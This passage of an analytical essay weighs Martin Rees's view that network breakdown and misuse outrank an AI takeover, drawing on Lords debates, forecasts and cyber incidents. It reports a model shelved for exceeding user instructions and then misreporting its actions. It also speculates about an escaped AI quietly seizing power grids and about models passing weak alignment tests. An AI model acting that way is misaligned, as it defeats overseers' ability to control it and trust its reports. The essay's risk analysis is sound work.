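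Rees had given McLachlan a reason not to fear such entities. Evolution favours intelligence and aggression, he said, but electronic beings would be designed, so they might have no motives we could understand and might live "entirely contemplative lives". That's possible, but design doesn't guarantee it, because companies and armies compete with one another and may well choose designs that help them win.

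In a later podcast, *If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside*, Faggella introduced Rees as someone who sees humanity as a stepping stone between Darwinian life and a new, designed form of intelligence. If the title is a fair account of his view, that view may help explain how he ranks the risks. Someone who would welcome conscious successors has less reason to consider a takeover the worst possible outcome, although stepping aside by choice isn't the same as losing control. Rees didn't raise this view in any of his three Lords speeches on AI, where most of his listeners would probably have disagreed with him.

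Rees still ranks his near-term worries in the same order. The podcast Keen On America interviewed him the day after it interviewed Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer and winner of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics. It contrasted Hinton's fear of AI itself with Rees's greater worry about engineered pathogens and the collapse of networks.

### Sabotage, and the limits of inspection

On 4 June 2026 the Lords discussed whether Britain needed a single AI law for all sectors. In *AI Regulation Bill*, Rees (2026) used fewer than 300 words and did not repeat his earlier points about carers, the right to an explanation, drug-style testing or evasive multinationals, possibly because speakers had only about two minutes each. In 2018 he had warned that many professionals would find their skills in less demand. In the Lords he called it "welcome" that machines supplement or even replace white-collar work, though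 he wanted national regulation.

Rees named Hinton as one of the experts who speak of human extinction, and said this "may be an exaggeration". That is a milder criticism than "scaremongering", since people can exaggerate a real danger in good faith. He remained more concerned about networks, but he now spoke of "breakdowns or sabotage", whereas in 2023 he had spoken only of failure. He called this the biggest scare of the coming decades.

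Sabotage makes his scenario more likely, because an attacker can defeat precautions that work well against accidents. If a power grid and its backup each fail by chance on one day in a thousand, independently of each other, both will fail on only one day in a million. But an attacker who can reach both can switch them off at the same time.

Rees thought this danger was harder to regulate than nuclear weapons. The "Atomic Energy Authority", by which he presumably meant the IAEA, works because building a bomb takes large, conspicuous facilities, which cyber criminals and makers of rogue viruses don't need.

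This is hard to reconcile with his 2021 preface, which offered the IAEA as a possible model for regulating new technology. He doesn't seem to have changed his mind after writing it, because he had already explained in 2019 why nuclear inspection wouldn't work for cyber and biotechnology. More likely, he had different people in mind. In the preface he was writing about conglomerates, which inspectors can find, and in the speech he was talking about criminals, who hide. He hasn't said which case is closer to that of the companies building the most powerful AI, which are easy to find but whose products criminals may use.

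Baroness Lloyd replied for the government and defended point-of-use regulation, which sets rules for how each sector applies AI rather than for model developers (Hansard, 2026). In 2024 the government had promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models. Lloyd now argued that AI is a general-purpose technology and that existing regulators understand their own sectors best. She added that the AI Security Institute, a government body, had tested over 30 models for harmful capabilities, and that Anthropic and OpenAI had strengthened their safeguards as a result.

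The institute's work resembles the testing Rees asked for in 2023, but unlike a drug regulator, it cannot keep a product off the market. It is only a unit within a government department, and Lord Tarassenko warned that a future government could close it overnight. Point-of-use regulation suits Rees's older examples, since a financial regulator can deal with credit ratings and a medical one with surgery. It is poorly suited to a cascading failure, which may start in one regulator's sector and do most of its damage in others.

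Lloyd came closest to addressing Rees's main worry when, in answer to another peer, she described a bill on cyber security and resilience. The bill would require organisations that provide essential services to manage cyber, physical and operational risks, whatever the cause. Rees had said that regulation is hard because the attackers are hard to find. But regulators can do a good deal about sabotage by regulating the companies that run grids and networks, which aren't hard to find. A power company that can restart without the internet, for example, is safer whoever attacks it.

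The June speech appears to be Rees's latest public statement on AI, but the debate has continued. In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, called for a new AI law and a single regulator (*Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, 2026). Two days later 42 fellows and foreign members of the Royal Society, which Rees once led, asked it to declare the pace of AI development an emergency. By the next day almost 200 researchers had signed, according to Times Higher Education's *Royal Society urged to declare AI ‘emergency’* (2026). The Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* gives the text of an October 2025 appeal that went further, demanding a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe and the public supported it.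 It is unconfirmed whether Rees signed either appeal.

On 30 November 2026 the Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact", an international agreement covering human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The independent checks are close to what Rees wanted in 2023. But the prime minister, Andy Burnham, argued for the agreement mainly by citing the need to keep humans in control of AI, and Rees considers the loss of that control a lesser danger than failing networks.

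## Should breakdown and misuse rank above takeover?

Rees's ranking rests on things that already happen, since hackers can close a factory without superintelligence. In the June 2026 debate, as Hansard records, Lord Taylor of Warwick named Heathrow airport, Marks & Spencer and Jaguar Land Rover as recent victims of hacking. Baroness Antrobus described a far worse case from March 2026, when American weapons hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, mostly schoolgirls. She didn't blame AI itself. People had failed to update the database of targets, and the military's system was making 1,000 decisions an hour, too many for anyone to check. Such a failure requires only a fast machine and people who rely on it, and it illustrates Rees's worry about dependence better than most of his own examples.

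People who put loss of control first start from what the AI companies are trying to build. In a Lords debate that January, Baroness Foster reported Geoffrey Hinton's warning that humanity has never met anything cleverer than itself and doesn't know how to manage it (Hansard 2026). Hinton told BBC Radio 4 in December 2024 that there was a 10 to 20 percent chance of AI wiping us out within thirty years. He could think of hardly any case of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one, except a baby controlling its mother.

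Lord Fairfax had made a similar case in the 2023 debate in which Rees spoke of scaremongering. In his speech, which appears in Parallel Parliament's *Advanced Artificial Intelligence Debate*, he argued that the central problem was the lack of any agreed method of control after two decades of work. He asked whether you would board an aeroplane if its engineers gave it a 5 percent chance of crashing. The comparison is stronger than he made it, because people can't opt out of a takeover the way they can refuse to board a plane. He was less fair to the doubters when he accused them of protecting their commercial interests, since Rees is a doubter and has no AI company to protect.

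Lord Watson, speaking in the same debate as Rees in June 2026, said that humans would lose control once AI systems could develop more AI by themselves. That conclusion needs another step, since people might still direct the work. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, provide one in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). They argue that companies are not on track to align an automated researcher, which means making it reliably pursue what its developers intend. A misaligned researcher would then be designing its own successors.

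In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that what happens depends on more than AI's capability. They expect AI to improve quickly but to transform society only as fast as people and organisations can change. They call resilience, the ability to absorb damage and recover from it, the most neglected defence. Rees would probably agree with them about what to do, even where he fears different risks.

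Mengesha argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that resilience is neglected because its benefits are spread across many people while its costs fall on a few. A power company that keeps spare transformers pays for all of them, but everyone benefits when they prevent a blackout. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* presents resilience as an alternative to restricting which models companies may release. Rees has asked for testing before release as well as resilience, and there's no obvious reason to choose between them.

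### Odds and stakes

Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 20 percent chance of a collapse that kills 5 percent of the world's 8 billion people, and a 1 percent chance of extinction. The collapse would kill 400 million people, so its expected death toll is 80 million. Extinction would kill all 8 billion, so its expected death toll is also 80 million. These figures count only people alive now, and giving any weight to future generations makes extinction the greater risk.

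So on expected deaths, Rees's ranking holds only if extinction through a takeover is less than a twentieth as likely as a collapse of that size. If the collapse is milder, extinction has to be even less likely by comparison. He has compared the misuse or malfunction of AI to a pandemic, and Covid's early toll in Britain was about 0.3 percent of the population, which would be 24 million people worldwide. A 20 percent chance of that gives 4.8 million expected deaths, the same as a 0.06 percent chance of extinction, or about one in 1,700. The 5 percent in Fairfax's aeroplane is more than eighty times as high.

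Rees doesn't seem to have published any odds for a takeover. He could fairly reply that calculations like these favour the biggest imagined disaster. Once they include trillions of future lives, almost any made-up probability will outweigh a real problem with the electricity supply. He could also say that a ranking should depend on what we can do about each risk. Engineers know roughly how to make a grid safer, but nobody knows how much a billion pounds would reduce the risk of takeover. That's a good argument for spending the next billion on grids, but a weaker one for worrying less about takeover, because not knowing how to prevent one doesn't make it less likely.

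Rees's ranking is harder to defend given his own rule that some disasters are so grave that even one is too many, however unlikely they look. He closed his June 2026 speech, in a remark about networks, with a similar proverb that an unfamiliar danger isn't necessarily improbable. A takeover by superintelligence is about as unfamiliar as a danger can be, and extinction would leave nobody to learn from it, the way people can learn from a blackout and build a better grid. It's hard to see how the rule could cover the grid but not the takeover. The rule doesn't make takeover the likelier danger, but it does mean Rees can't rank it lower just because it sounds like science fiction.

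Better evidence would make estimates of both risks more precise. We learn more from each large outage about how many people die and how fast services return. Researchers can also measure whether models become easier or harder to correct as they grow more capable, and Rees's low estimate of the takeover risk would be much more plausible if they steadily became easier to correct. The ranking also depends on how much we should care about people who don't exist yet, which measurement can't settle.

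### How soon, and under whose control?

The other natural reason to rank takeover lower is that it seems further off. In 2018 Rees thought machines might never learn about people by watching them. Baroness Bennett raised a related doubt in January 2026, saying that more and more experts think AI won't reach human level without a body. Both could be right about robots and still wrong about the danger Watson described, because AI research doesn't require eyes or hands.

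OpenAI now has figures for that kind of work. In *Research acceleration* (2026), which it published in September, the company announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". It meant a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the newer numbers, for tasks that researchers handed to agents and the agents finished without help:

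| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

The researchers also changed which tasks they handed over, so some of the gain may come from choosing tasks better. But other measures have moved in the same direction. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) examined how badly OpenAI's models predict company code they haven't seen. From 2022, the error fell by about 0.022 a year on the paper's scale. Since February 2026 it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast.

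METR, the evaluation group that published that analysis, also estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the increase, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the historical rate. METR couldn't run a controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative.

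That estimate did the most to change the AI Futures Project's forecasts. Lifland and colleagues now all think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this as the point at which a company would rather keep its AI researchers and fire all its human ones than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Their simplest extrapolations give dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028.

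It is hard to know how far to trust forecasts that change this fast. In August, less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of the group's model gave under a 4 percent chance that AI would be speeding up progress this much by November. The group could be wrong again. But its mistake was to underestimate AI, which Rees says DeepMind's staff also did with AlphaGo.

Kapoor and colleagues make a better objection, that most of these measures use tasks whose answers are easy to check, and AI does much worse when the goal is open. When they had leading agents do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers. OpenAI's researchers also complain about the agents' judgment, according to The Rundown AI. They credited people with the particular ideas they were asked about behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped produce key insights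 for the later GPT-6.2 Astra. So the agents' judgment may be improving.

The AI Futures Project had already answered the argument about slow institutions in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, which predicts that AI will start improving itself within two to ten years and become capable enough to make such bottlenecks irrelevant. This is the main disagreement between the two groups. A very capable machine could still have to wait for a clinical trial or a planning inquiry, but only if people can still enforce the delay.

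Whether they can is a question of control, on which the evidence is mixed. In September 2026 OpenAI scrapped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra over concerns from internal testing (CNA, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026). According to IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026), the model could go beyond a user's instructions and then give an inaccurate account of what it had done. The company confirmed the decision, telling reporters that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026).

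Someone on Rees's side can rightly point out that the tests worked and that overstepping an instruction is far from seizing power. But eight years after Rees asked whether such machines would remain docile, a leading company had trained a model that it couldn't trust to stay within its task, and only the company's own judgment kept it off the market. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, calls AI an "alien mind" and hopes for a slowdown.

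All of this came after Rees's June speech, so he may have changed his mind. On present evidence, he can no longer rely on the idea that takeover belongs to a later generation than cyberattacks. The forecast will be easy to check by seeing whether any company is ready to do without its human researchers by the end of 2027. Reviewers can keep judging the agents' papers in the meantime. Control will be harder to judge, since a model might pass its alignment tests either because it is safe or because the tests are poor.

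### Fragile networks

Two recent failures illustrate what Rees fears, though AI caused neither. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty software update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, less than 1 percent of the total, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed appointments. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the machines by hand, and getting nearly all of them running again took about ten days.

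On 28 April 2025 mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. Voltage on the grid rose too high, and power plants disconnected to prevent damage, which pushed the voltage higher still. The whole system went down in less than a minute. Operators restored Portugal's grid by about midnight and Spain's by about four in the morning, some sixteen hours after the collapse. The Spanish government's investigators found no sign of a cyberattack.

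These cases support Rees on how quickly a small fault can spread. They give less support to his claim that cities without power would become anarchic within days, because the power came back too soon to test it. Recovery was easier because most other systems still worked. Spain could draw on France and Morocco to restart its grid, and over 99 percent of Windows machines did not crash.

Deliberate damage can cause longer outages. In January 2026 arsonists cut the power to part of Berlin. Baroness Bennett told the Lords that 45,000 households, four hospitals and 74 care homes lost their supply on a Saturday, and that many did not get it back until Wednesday. Burning a few cables thus caused an outage several times as long as the failure of an entire peninsula's grid. She also cited a claim by the Council on Geostrategy, a think tank, that cutting 60 undersea cables, or perhaps fewer, could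 stop 99 percent of data flows. A global cascade of the kind Rees describes would probably need attacks like these in many places at once, so that no neighbour could help.

Attacking a hundred networks at once used to take many skilled people, but AI could do that work. Lord Clement-Jones told the January debate that in September 2025 Anthropic had detected the first documented large-scale espionage campaign to use AI agents. In spring 2026 the company gave a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected partners because of its skill at hacking. Britain's AI Security Institute tested it and found that it could sometimes complete a simulated attack on a company network, which no earlier model had done. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the result doesn't show that Mythos could bring down a well-guarded grid.

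By September OpenAI had gone further, writing in *Path to Astra* that its model GPT-6 Astra, with the right tools and access, could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Astra was the first model OpenAI had rated "Critical" for cybersecurity, and the company added stronger safeguards for its release.

Defenders can use the same skill to find and fix the flaws first. But an attacker can use a flaw on the day a model finds it, while a power company has to test the repair and may have to shut something down to install it. The institutional slowness that Kapoor and colleagues describe both helps and hurts here. *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes safety-critical fields where the use of AI lags decades behind its invention. One reason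 for caution is a sepsis detection tool that did well in its maker's tests and then missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. That caution should keep unreliable AI out of control rooms for a while, which ought to reassure Rees, but it doesn't stop people from using AI to attack those control rooms.

Network failure and takeover may also not be separate risks. An AI that escaped control would need some way to act on the world, and badly defended networks would provide one. A model with GPT-6 Astra's ability to break into systems and GPT-6.1 Astra's tendency to exceed its instructions would not need a criminal to direct it. Rees ranks hackers and runaway AI as competing priorities, but both may exploit the same unrepaired flaw.

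A saboteur and an AI would probably behave differently once inside a power grid. The saboteur wants the grid to fail, but the AI needs electricity and data centres to keep running, so it would have more reason to take over the grid quietly than to break it. Backup generators would help against the saboteur but do little about the AI. In the January debate, Baroness Kidron described a slower route to losing control. She expects AI to evade control because we have built systems in which "no one is responsible" and nobody can intervene in time. Her concern is close to Rees's fear of dependence, and control could be lost this way without an attack.

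Tests on realistic copies of grid control systems, with active defenders, would give a much better measure of how far AI has raised the risk than tests on a simulated office network. Investigators could also record how much of the work AI did in each real attack, and whether anyone had told it to do that work.

### Can inspectors find an AI as they find a bomb factory?

The companies that train the strongest models need large, conspicuous facilities, unlike Rees's cyber criminals. Lord Goldsmith pointed out in January that those models depend on advanced chips, which are made with scarce lithography machines and installed in massive data centres. He asked who should have access to the chips and whether data centres should have emergency shutdown mechanisms, as nuclear power plants do. On this evidence, the builders of a possible superintelligence seem much more like the builders of a bomb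 than Rees's comparison suggests.

The comparison no longer holds once a model is trained. A bomb maker needs more uranium for every bomb, but anyone who has a trained model's weights, the numbers that determine what it does, can copy them. Lifland and colleagues think that China could probably steal the recipe for training a superhuman AI researcher, and maybe its weights. Some developers publish their models' weights. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* warns that users can cheaply remove the safeguards from some models, especially these open-weight ones. Open-weight models are some months behind the best, so a dangerous ability that only a few companies have today may be available to anyone next year.

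Falling costs also support Rees's pessimism. If, for illustration, the cost of training a model to a given standard fell tenfold every year, a run that costs $1 billion now would cost $1 million in three years. Inspectors who can find a billion-dollar data centre would have little hope of finding every million-dollar one.

Inspection therefore suits takeover better than misuse. A takeover would most likely begin with the strongest models, which only a few companies can train, so inspectors could visit all of those companies, whereas criminals can use older models. This is awkward for Rees, because the kind of international body he favours may be able to do most about takeover, the danger he ranks lower. The better remedy for misuse is probably the one that Kapoor and colleagues recommend, since they also expect highly capable models to stay widely available.

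Governments could test whether inspection works by letting inspectors count the chips in known data centres, then having another team try to hide a large training run from them. For misuse, the important figure is the time between a leading model acquiring a dangerous skill and an open-weight model matching it. Rees is too pessimistic about control if hospitals and power companies can repair most of the flaws the leading model finds within that time, but he is right if the repairs take years and the open-weight model catches up in a few months.
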